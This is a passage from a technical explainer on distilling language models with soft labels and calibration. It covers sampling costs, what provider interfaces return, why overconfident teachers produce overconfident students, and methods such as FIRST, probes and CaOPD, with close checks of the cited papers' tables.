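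Pooling fails when the student memorizes the response to each prompt instead of learning the pattern across prompts. It also fails when the responses are not fair samples. A low sampling temperature biases them, and filtering can bias them in the same way. A developer who keeps only the majority answer to each prompt is left with a top-1 label. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the developer discards nine-tenths of its wrong answers, 96% of the remaining answers are right. Discarding wrong answers also makes hard questions rarer in the training set, so the student gets less practice with the cases in which it should be unsure.

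### How many samples it takes

Repeated sampling protects against the effects of memorization, because a student that memorizes ten responses to a prompt will at least reproduce their frequencies. The toy teacher has an entropy of 0.89. A single response has zero entropy, while the frequencies in ten responses have an average entropy of 0.71, and those in 100 responses about 0.87. Ten samples recover most of the teacher's spread, but they capture rare answers much less well.

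If the teacher gives an answer with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The frequency of that answer in the samples has a typical relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

so getting this error down to a tenth of $p$ takes $100(1-p)/p$ samples.

| Probability of the answer | Chance that 10 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Samples to estimate it within a tenth |
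|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0006% | 3 | 43 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 | 400 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

The last column uses one standard error, so about a third of the estimates would still be off by more than a tenth. Cutting that share to one in 20 takes almost four times as many samples.

Output from GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At 500 tokens per response, 9,900 responses cost about $250. That buys either a decent estimate of how often the teacher gives one particular 1% answer to one prompt, or a single response to each of 9,900 prompts. Covering more prompts is usually better for a student that pools information across prompts. Sampling the same prompt many times makes more sense for a small number of prompts where a rare outcome matters, such as requests that the teacher occasionally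 refuses.

Counting also requires deciding which responses give the same answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but two long responses almost never match word for word, so a developer has to group them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure confidence. The frequencies then describe whole answers and leave out the teacher's wording.

### What the providers' interfaces return

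Some interfaces return token probabilities, which can spare a developer from estimating them by counting sampled responses. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can request the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets a placeholder value of −9999. The result is a truncated label with K = 20, which would inflate the student's confidence if the developer used it unchanged. But the interface doesn't rescale the probabilities, so the developer can calculate the missing probability and assign it to a ghost token.

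OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't offer even this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities or set a temperature only with reasoning turned off. These two models have no setting that turns it off, although GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities and returns exactly one response per call, so ten samples take ten calls.

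*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that Google's Gemini interface on the Vertex AI cloud platform provides more, returning probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. According to Google's reference documentation, the chosen token may fall outside the top candidates, so even a rare choice can come with its probability. However, a developer reported in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer Interactions interface lacks these options.

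Providers also restrict the settings that determine whether samples are fair. Temperature has no effect in the thinking mode of DeepSeek's models, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent. The English page allows any temperature from 0 to 1, but according to the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than the default of 0.99. Top_p limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches the given value. A developer wants a temperature of 1 for distillation, but a top_p of 0.99 still removes up to 1% of the distribution at each token. In the toy example, the probabilities of the first four cities add up to exactly 0.99, so Paris would never appear.

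Token probabilities can also mislead when the teacher reasons before it answers. Suppose 70% of a teacher's chains of reasoning conclude that the capital is Canberra and 30% conclude that it is Sydney, and the teacher then writes the chosen city with a probability of 0.99. An interface that returned token probabilities would show 0.99 for whichever city came up. The teacher's actual probability of answering Canberra is

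$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

and repeated sampling would reveal it. For such a teacher, answer frequencies are a better record of its uncertainty than the probabilities attached to any one response.

### Asking the teacher for a number

The substitute that takes the least compute is to ask the teacher how sure it is. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared this with the alternatives on tasks such as rating how polite a text is from 0 to 100. They counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points. For repeated sampling, they measured confidence as the largest share of a model's ratings that fit in a window twice as wide as that distance.

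For seven of the eight models, repeated sampling gave worse-calibrated confidence than asking the model to state its confidence. For GPT-5-nano, the ECE was 57% with repeated sampling and 35% with stated confidence. Answer frequencies can describe the teacher accurately and still poorly predict whether its answers are correct, because a model may give nearly the same wrong rating every time. For the four open models with readable token probabilities, the probability of the written rating was the best-calibrated measure, with an ECE of 19% to 23%. That may be partly luck, because a model that spreads its probability across 71, 72 and 73 assigns little to each, even if all three would count as correct.

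Wang and colleagues then turned GPT-5-nano's stated confidence into soft labels. They divided the rating scale into 10 classes (11 for one dataset), assigned the stated confidence to the class containing the teacher's rating, and split the remaining probability among the other classes. If the teacher rated a text 72 with 80% confidence, the class containing 72 got 0.80 and the other nine shared 0.20. They trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on these labels.

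The student was better calibrated than its teacher on all nine datasets. On average, ECE fell from 40.3% to 22.8%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), fell from 0.376 to 0.248, and lower is better. The improvement in ECE was largest for politeness, from 36.5% to 10.6%, while for hate speech the student's ECE was still 46.8%. (The paper's text gives the average starting ECE as 0.408 and reports a worse Brier score on statements from the US Federal Reserve, but its table gives 0.403 and shows an improvement.)

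These labels carry little dark knowledge because the teacher states only how confident it is in its rating, not which other ratings are plausible. If the remaining probability is split equally among the other classes, the label for a rating of 72 gives 5 the same probability as 65. This is label smoothing with an amount that varies from text to text. The results also compare the student only with its teacher. A BERT model trained on the same ratings without the stated confidence might have improved on the teacher too.

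The student's confidence estimates were still poor. A model that always states 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy, and the student averaged 0.248. The researchers lowered ECE to 2.3% and the Brier score to 0.161 by correcting GPT-5-nano's stated confidence directly with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. But this required about 1,000 human-rated examples per dataset. It also tended to move every confidence toward the model's average accuracy, which leaves little information about which ratings to trust.

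## Students of overconfident teachers

A student trained on soft labels learns its teacher's probabilities whether or not they are right. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher on algebra word problems with five answer choices. Its average confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was 44.7%. They distilled its answer probabilities into DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. The student's average confidence was 48% and its accuracy was 26.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

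They then replaced the teacher's answer probabilities with those of a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answers | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's answers | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe of the teacher | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The gap in the last column is a lower bound on the ECE, because underconfident and overconfident predictions cancel in an average but not in the ECE. The large gaps therefore prove that the teacher and its first student were badly calibrated, but the small gaps only suggest that the probe and its student were well calibrated.

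### What the probe reads

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state. Brown and Russell's probe instead takes the hidden states of all 28 layers at the last token of the prompt, 100,352 numbers in total, and converts them into probabilities for the five answers. Training the probe on the correct answers to about 2,000 problems leaves the teacher unchanged.

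Brown and Russell argue that the output layer distorts information in the hidden states about both the answer and the teacher's uncertainty. The probe's higher accuracy supports the claim about the answer. But the probe may be better calibrated simply because it was trained on correct answers to this kind of problem, and so was penalized for each confident mistake. A fairer comparison would use the same correct answers to fit a temperature for the teacher. This couldn't raise the teacher's accuracy, but it might remove most of its overconfidence without access to hidden states.

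The probe also barely improved the student's accuracy. Its student got 29.4% of the problems right, compared with 29.3% for a student trained on the correct answers alone. The paper says its method matches or exceeds such training on all four benchmarks, but its results table shows lower accuracy on two. The main benefit was better calibration, which the paper measured on only one dataset.

### Where teachers get their overconfidence

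The teacher in this experiment is a chat model and, like most models that developers distill, was instruction-tuned. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare open models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, although their developers had used different instruction datasets.

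The researchers also tuned several base models themselves. The table gives the resulting ECE on MMLU for three public instruction datasets.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.4% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.3% | 34.1% | 35.3% |

Llama 3's ECE was three times as high with one dataset as with another, so a developer has to measure a teacher's calibration rather than infer it from instruction tuning alone. Label smoothing during tuning lowered every figure in the table, in most cases to under 3%, with little effect on accuracy, but it can also erase information about which wrong answers are nearly right.

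Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal features less varied. They cite a theorem in which the upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data rises as features become less varied. But the error doesn't necessarily rise with its upper limit, so the theorem only weakly supports their explanation.

Chat models usually go through preference training as well. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can also reduce calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues found. The instruction-tuning evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024 answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ in newer teachers.

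### Does a better-calibrated teacher help?

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers into each of two small students on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. They scored the teachers with adaptive calibration error, which checks the probabilities of all classes, not only the top one, and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Differences in this score accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, compared with only 68% and 56% for differences in the teachers' accuracy. This agrees with Menon and colleagues' argument that the best teacher is the one with the best probabilities. But the 17 teachers also differed in design, which could affect both their calibration and their students.

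In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the same teacher and changed only its confidence, dividing its logits by 1.5 before distillation. The student's accuracy improved in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairs, by 0.13 to 2.17 percentage points. They reported calibration for two of these pairs. The average confidences in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracies and its separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence.

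| Teacher and student | Teacher's confidence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1, unchanged | 88.7% | 79.4% | 89.6% | 72.7% |
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1, softened | 78.8% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2, unchanged | 86.8% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2, softened | 77.5% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.9% |

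The students of the unchanged teachers were almost exactly as confident as their teachers. Softening the teachers cut the students' excess confidence from about 17 points to 8 in the first pair and from 11 points to 2 in the second.

Whether calibration caused the gains in accuracy is less clear. Softening the ResNet32x4 teacher raised its adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet its student improved. In another teacher-student pair, higher temperatures that made the teacher underconfident also produced good students. Kim, Park and colleagues point out that their students trained partly on the correct labels, which assign a probability of 1 to one class, so an underconfident teacher may balance them. If that is right, the best teacher for this kind of training is somewhat less confident than a calibrated one.

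### A calibrated student from an uncalibrated teacher

A student can also avoid its teacher's overconfidence by learning from another source at the same time. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) left the teacher unchanged. Their student matched the teacher's soft labels on ordinary pictures and also trained on altered pictures that the teacher never processed. One alteration, CutMix, pastes a patch of one picture onto another and splits the label between them, so the student regularly trains on examples where it should be unsure.

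With a ResNet32x4 teacher and a ShuffleNetV1 student, the teacher's ECE was 6.8%. The student's ECE was 9.6% after distillation without CutMix and 3.6% after distillation with it. CutMix also raised the student's accuracy from 71.9% to 74.6%. In all six of the paper's teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, the student distilled with CutMix was better calibrated than its teacher.

However, the teacher may have contributed little to the student's good calibration. The researchers divided the soft-label loss by the number of classes (100), which greatly reduced the teacher's influence. They report that this change alone improved the student's calibration and lowered its accuracy. Their main results also don't include a student trained with CutMix but without a teacher, so it isn't clear that the soft labels helped calibration at all.

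Mishra and colleagues cite *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed a student's accuracy and its fidelity, or how closely it matches its teacher. Lower fidelity can be an advantage when the teacher is overconfident.

### Correcting the labels with FIRST

A developer who wants the teacher's knowledge without its overconfidence can correct the probabilities before the student trains on them. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, do this for language models. They first finetune a large teacher on the task. They then run it over the training text and store its five most probable tokens at each position, which hold more than 95% of the probability on average. Next, they adjust the five stored probabilities $P_i$:

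$$P_i' = \frac{\exp(P_i/c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp(P_j/c)}$$

They try values of $c$ between 0 and 1 and keep the one that gives the lowest ECE on held-out data. The student then trains to match the adjusted probabilities.

The paper calls this temperature scaling, but its formula divides probabilities instead of logits, which corrects the top confidence but discards much of the dark knowledge. With $c = 0.3$, a value the paper uses as an example, a teacher that is certain of one token gets an adjusted confidence of 0.875, the highest any label can have. The toy teacher's probabilities for the five cities become 0.66, 0.12, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. Sydney goes from 20 times as likely as Paris to less than twice as likely. An ordinary temperature that lowered Canberra to the same 0.66 would have kept Sydney about 15 times as likely as Paris.

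The students were still much better calibrated. The table gives ECE for 7-billion-parameter students on two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The models tested on CommonsenseQA had trained on questions from that dataset, while those tested on OpenBookQA had trained only on general instructions.

| Model family and test | Teacher | Student, correct answers only | Student, plain distillation | Student, FIRST |
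|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, CommonsenseQA | 10.2% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2, CommonsenseQA | 12.0% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenLlama, CommonsenseQA | 13.2% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 1, OpenBookQA | 20.2% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2, OpenBookQA | 28.7% | 30.1% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenLlama, OpenBookQA | 13.4% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 8.2% |

FIRST students were also 0.3 to 7.4 points more accurate than plainly distilled ones in these six comparisons. In one example, three students were asked whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north, and all wrongly chose Oslo. The student trained on hard labels was 92% confident, the plainly distilled one 83% and the FIRST student 52%.

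The adjustment didn't improve the Llama 1 student's calibration on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its ECE was 4.0% with or without the adjustment. The students distilled without the adjustment also trained on only five tokens per position, and this truncation may have caused some of their overconfidence. The main comparison omits the alternative that takes the least work, which is to distill as usual and then fit a temperature to the finished student.

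### Making the teacher less certain where it is wrong

A single correction treats all of the teacher's predictions alike, although an overconfident teacher may be perfectly reliable on easy questions. Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, tries to lower the teacher's confidence mainly on hard ones. It first finetunes the teacher with the loss

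$$L = -\lambda_1 \log p_y - \lambda_2 (1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y - \lambda_3\, w(x)\, H(p)$$

where $p_y$ is the teacher's probability for the correct answer. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second adds weight to examples that the teacher gets wrong. With $\gamma = 10$, the paper's setting, the factor $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ is 0.35 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, and practically zero when it has 0.9. The third term rewards entropy, and its weight $w(x)$ is large only when the correct answer has a low probability.

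The second step edits the teacher's remaining mistakes. If the teacher's top answer $k$ is wrong, the method moves some probability from $k$ to the correct answer:

$$\delta = \min\bigl\{\eta\, p_k,\; m\,(p_k - p_y)\bigr\}$$

The paper uses $\eta = 0.5$ and $m = 0.7$. Suppose a teacher gives Sydney 0.60 and Canberra 0.30. The two limits are 0.30 and 0.21, so the smaller amount, 0.21, moves from Sydney to Canberra, leaving Sydney with 0.39 and Canberra with 0.51. The label now ranks the right city first, still gives Sydney substantial probability, and keeps the same ratios among the other cities.

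The researchers tested this with BERT classifiers, mostly on tasks such as sorting customers' requests by purpose. For a small four-layer student, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 88.2% with plain distillation to 92.5%. The largest gain was on Banking77, a dataset with 77 kinds of banking request, where accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.2%. The method made little difference on tasks with only two classes, where there is no ranking of wrong answers to preserve. The first step also slightly lowered the teacher's own accuracy on several datasets, but other distillation methods usually produced better students from the modified teacher than from the original.

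Despite the name, the new students had a higher ECE over all predictions than all three comparison methods on every dataset. On Banking77 it was 35.9%, against 3.9% to 7.6%, because these students were right more than nine times in ten but had an average confidence of less than 60%. The paper's main calibration table covers only wrong predictions, where the new students score far better (0.277 against 0.747 or more on Banking77). Accuracy on wrong predictions is zero by definition, so the "ECE" in that table is just the average confidence in wrong answers, and any student can lower it by being less confident about everything.

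Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the underconfidence and argue that it is safer than overconfidence. Their stronger evidence is that the student's confidence better separates right predictions from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong prediction chosen at random, the student is more confident in the right one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for plain distillation. Fitting a temperature afterward might raise the student's confidence to the right level without losing much of this separation.

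### When the teacher's confidence is wrong for the student

Even a calibrated teacher can leave a weaker student overconfident. After softening, the ResNet32x4 teacher's confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but the ShuffleNetV1 student was still 8 points too confident. It was slightly more confident than its teacher and almost 6 points less accurate. The WRN-16-2 student was about as accurate as its teacher, and the remaining gap between its confidence and accuracy was only about 2 points.

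By contrast, small students of much larger teachers stayed well calibrated in the pretraining experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, but the students rarely saw the same text twice. The image students trained on the same pictures 240 times and could memorize each one's label. The teacher had also trained on those pictures, so it was probably more confident about them than about new ones.

The problem is more basic when the confidence concerns the model's own success. A 70% chance that a blurry photo shows a cat doesn't depend on which model is looking at it. But the chance that an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) will finish its task depends on which agent is working on it. Lin and colleagues define a calibration-transfer gap for this case. Let $\hat R(h)$ be an estimate of the probability that the task will succeed, given the history $h$ of what has happened so far,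 and suppose that it is calibrated for the teacher. Let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The gap for a student $\pi_S$ is

$$\Delta(\pi_S) = \sup_c \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\bigl[\,Y \mid \hat R(h) = c\,\bigr] - c \,\Bigr|$$

The formula gives the largest difference, over all confidence levels $c$, between $c$ and the student's accuracy on predictions made with that confidence. It is stricter than ECE, which averages the differences.

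Suppose ten steps of a task remain, and the teacher gets each step right 98% of the time and the student 95%. If the steps are independent, the teacher finishes 82% of such tasks and the student 60%. An 82% estimate of the chance of finishing is therefore correct for the teacher but 22 points too high for the student, although their accuracy on each step differs by only 3 points.

The student's mistakes can also lead it into situations that the teacher seldom encountered, where nobody has checked the estimated chance of success. On-policy distillation might narrow this gap because it trains the student on the situations it gets into, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. None of the 120 core papers in their survey measured whether predictions of success remained calibrated on tasks that a distilled student carried out itself.

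## Whether stated confidence and hedging survive distillation

Unlike a token probability, a hedge such as "I'm about 70% sure" is part of the teacher's text, so hard labels can pass it on. How often the student sees it depends on how the developer samples. Suppose a teacher opens 30% of its answers to a type of question with "I think" and gives the rest without a hedge. At temperature 1, about 30% of the sampled responses will have the hedge. At temperature 0.5, the share falls to about 16%, and a developer who always takes the most probable opening gets no hedges.

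A bigger problem is that the confidence statements and hedges a student copies reflect the teacher's uncertainty about its own knowledge. A confidence level that is right for the teacher may be too high for a weaker student. The copied levels may be better at ranking questions by difficulty than at estimating the student's accuracy. If the questions that are hard for the teacher are also hard for the student, the copied levels will still be lower where the student tends to fail.

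### Students repeat the confidence in their training text

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained students on text that differed almost only in the stated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that ended each answer with a confidence from 1 to 100. They then replaced that number with one of three others: the score from a probe of the model's hidden states (the kind of label source that Brown and Russell used), the share of samples that gave the same answer, or the share that were right. They trained a further student on responses that kept the model's own number. All the students started from the base version of Qwen3-14B.

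The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training used only TriviaQA questions, so the other three datasets test whether the confidence carries over.

| Confidence in the training text | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
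|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 17.8% | 54.2% | 0.715 |
| Model's own number | 15.9% | 52.2% | 0.723 |
| Share with the same answer | 6.3% | 23.6% | 0.753 |
| Share that were right | 9.3% | 22.7% | 0.747 |
| Probe score | 2.4% | 11.3% | 0.783 |

All the students got about 75% of the TriviaQA questions right and 28% of the others, so the labels changed their confidence but not their answers. Each student also reproduced the errors in its own labels. In the quarter of cases where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's score, the student trained on probe scores stayed within 16 points of the probe, while the student trained on the model's stated confidence was 59 points away. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe score was far above the answer frequency, the frequency was 38 points too low, and the student trained on it also learned confidence that was too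 low. These hard labels, with one written number per response, were enough to teach either good or bad calibration.

Surprisingly, the success rate (the share of sampled responses that are correct) estimates the model's accuracy on a training question better than the probe does, yet it trained a worse student. Xi and colleagues tested two hybrid labels. The first kept the probe's ordering of the responses but used the success rates' values, and its student had an ECE of 14.5% on the other datasets. The second combined the success rates' ordering with the probe's values and gave 23.3%, so the ordering mattered most. Their explanation is that the probe uses only information encoded in the model's hidden states, which a student can learn to infer from the question. A success rate also reflects quirks of individual questions, which the student can only memorize. It seems plausible to me that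 confidence labels in general need to be predictable by the student as well as accurate.

The experiment is a limited test of distillation because the teacher and student came from the same model family and had nearly the same knowledge, so a confidence level that suited the teacher also suited the student. In addition, none of the labels were low for firmly held mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, every source of confidence still averaged between 65% and 89%.

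Training only the final confidence number can also leave a response inconsistent. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an existing method that trains only this number. Among its responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, 28.0% ended with a number more than 20 points away from the earlier one. For the probe student, the figure was 0.1%, because the researchers had rewritten both numbers and discarded responses whose wording didn't match the confidence, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.

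### Turning answer frequencies into words

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained a model to state its confidence in phrases instead of numbers. They sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how often each answer came up. They then fitted a curve that maps these frequencies to the observed share of right answers, and sorted the corrected probabilities into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They finetuned the model on its own answers, each with its confidence phrase attached. The table compares the result with asking the original model for one of these phrases.

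| Model and test | AUROC, asked | AUROC, finetuned | Accuracy, asked | Accuracy, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

Before finetuning, Llama's confidence phrases had almost no relation to its accuracy. On SocialIQA, a test about social situations, it was right 68.4% of the time at its lowest confidence level and 65.1% at its highest. After finetuning, the answers it marked "high" or "very high" were right 83.3% of the time. Without the correction step, the AUROC was 0.680 instead of 0.784. The fitted curve can't reorder the answers, so this gain presumably came from dividing them more usefully among the five phrases.

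The paper reports no notable drop in overall accuracy, but accuracy was 0.9 to 8.1 points lower than with simple asking in all four comparisons. The wrong answers in the training text may be part of the cause. Training on a wrong answer marked "very low confidence" teaches the model when to express low confidence, but it also teaches the model to give that answer. When Hager and colleagues raised the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three for a small T5 model, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. Filtering out the wrong answers avoids this loss of accuracy but leaves the student fewer examples of when to express low confidence.

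### A teacher with the answer in its prompt

Self-distillation creates the largest gap between the teacher's information and the student's, because the teacher's prompt contains extra material such as a worked solution. That material changes both the teacher's entropy and the confidence it states.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, every response ends with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the distillation loss covers those tokens too. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher puts most of its probability on numbers close to 1, which is reasonable because it is very likely to be right. But the student has to produce the number from the question alone.

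Write $\mu(x)$ for the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ for the teacher's chance when it also has the material $z$. If $z$ carries information about success that isn't in the question, no function $g$ of the question alone can match the teacher's chance. The smallest possible squared error is

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\bigr] > 0$$

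The best the student can do is to state the teacher's average chance over all the material it might have had. Developers choose material that helps, so this average is too high for the student:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

If the student solves half of some class of problems and the teacher, with solutions, solves 98%, then a student that copies the teacher's perfectly calibrated statements will claim 98% and be right half the time. (The paper also says that the student's best estimate of the teacher's chance equals $\mu(x)$. That holds only if the material doesn't raise the success rate on average, but the argument for optimism doesn't need it.)

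### Does distillation make overconfidence worse?

Zhang and colleagues say it does. They tested two existing self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. The teacher gets an expert's demonstration in SDFT, and successful attempts or feedback in SDPO. Each cell below gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percent, and the resulting gap.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
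|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science questions | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose in all eight cases, as the argument implies. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed in every case, although by about a point or less for Qwen3-8B on tool use. The paper's table therefore contradicts the claim in its text that distillation widens the gap. The results do support the conclusion that these students remained badly overconfident and that their confidence didn't become more cautious as they became more accurate.

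The paper also compares SDPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and has no teacher. GRPO left a higher ECE than SDPO in three of the four settings (e.g. 35.3% against 28.6% for Olmo on science questions). Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make a model overconfident, as can training with a teacher that has the answer.

The clearest damage is to the student's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this as the chance that a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. SDFT cut this score from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B on tool use and from 0.488 to 0.397 for Olmo on science questions, but the score rose in the other two SDFT settings and in all four SDPO settings. The Qwen3-8B student stated nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 99.6%, and unlike AUROC, this score gives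 no credit for ties. The 0.085 therefore doesn't mean that the student was usually more confident in its mistakes, but a user could learn almost nothing from its confidence about which tool calls to check.

### Replacing the number with the student's success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), leaves the teacher's influence on the reasoning alone and changes only the confidence:

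1. The student answers the question $K$ times without help, and a checker marks each answer $a_k$ right ($R = 1$) or wrong ($R = 0$). The success rate is $\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R(x, a_k)$.
2. The student writes one more response, and the developer overwrites its stated confidence with $\hat\mu(x)$.
3. The developer makes the same change in the teacher's extra material, so that the teacher also expects that number.
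4. Both models score the edited response, and training reduces the reverse KL between them as usual.

If the student gets five of eight attempts right, it is trained to state a confidence of 0.625 on that question, regardless of how certain the teacher is. Eight attempts were enough in practice. The method needs no additional sampling with SDPO, which already generates several attempts per question.

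Adding CaOPD to SDFT cut the ECE in all four settings, from 30–49% to 18–27%. Accuracy changed by less than a point on science questions and rose by 3.0 and 4.5 points on tool use. The ranking score for Qwen3-8B on tool use recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, reinforcement learning that directly penalizes miscalibrated confidence had an ECE of 14.3%, close to the 14.1% for CaOPD with SDPO, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.3%.

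The correction can overshoot and leave the student underconfident. On science questions, Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT and CaOPD stated an average confidence of 38.2% but was right 50.0% of the time. On tool use, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was only −0.7 points, which the paper presents as near-perfect alignment, but the ECE was still 22.8% because large errors in both directions canceled out. The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on tool use, the student's ECE on chemistry questions was 35.8%, compared with 59.9% without CaOPD.

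CaOPD's target is the share of sampled answers that are correct. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, this kind of label produced a worse student than a probe's score did, so a probe might improve CaOPD too. But CaOPD measures the success rate of the student being trained, so its target, unlike a fixed set of labels, can change as the student improves.

### Doubt in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models also express doubt while they work, with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". These words seem to influence what the model does next as well as inform the reader, because a model that has written "wait, is that correct?" often goes back and checks.

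Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten such words appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to 100 hard math problems, varying how much help the prompt contained. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

| In the prompt besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
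|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution at hand | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter responses, but the rate per token also fell by two-thirds.

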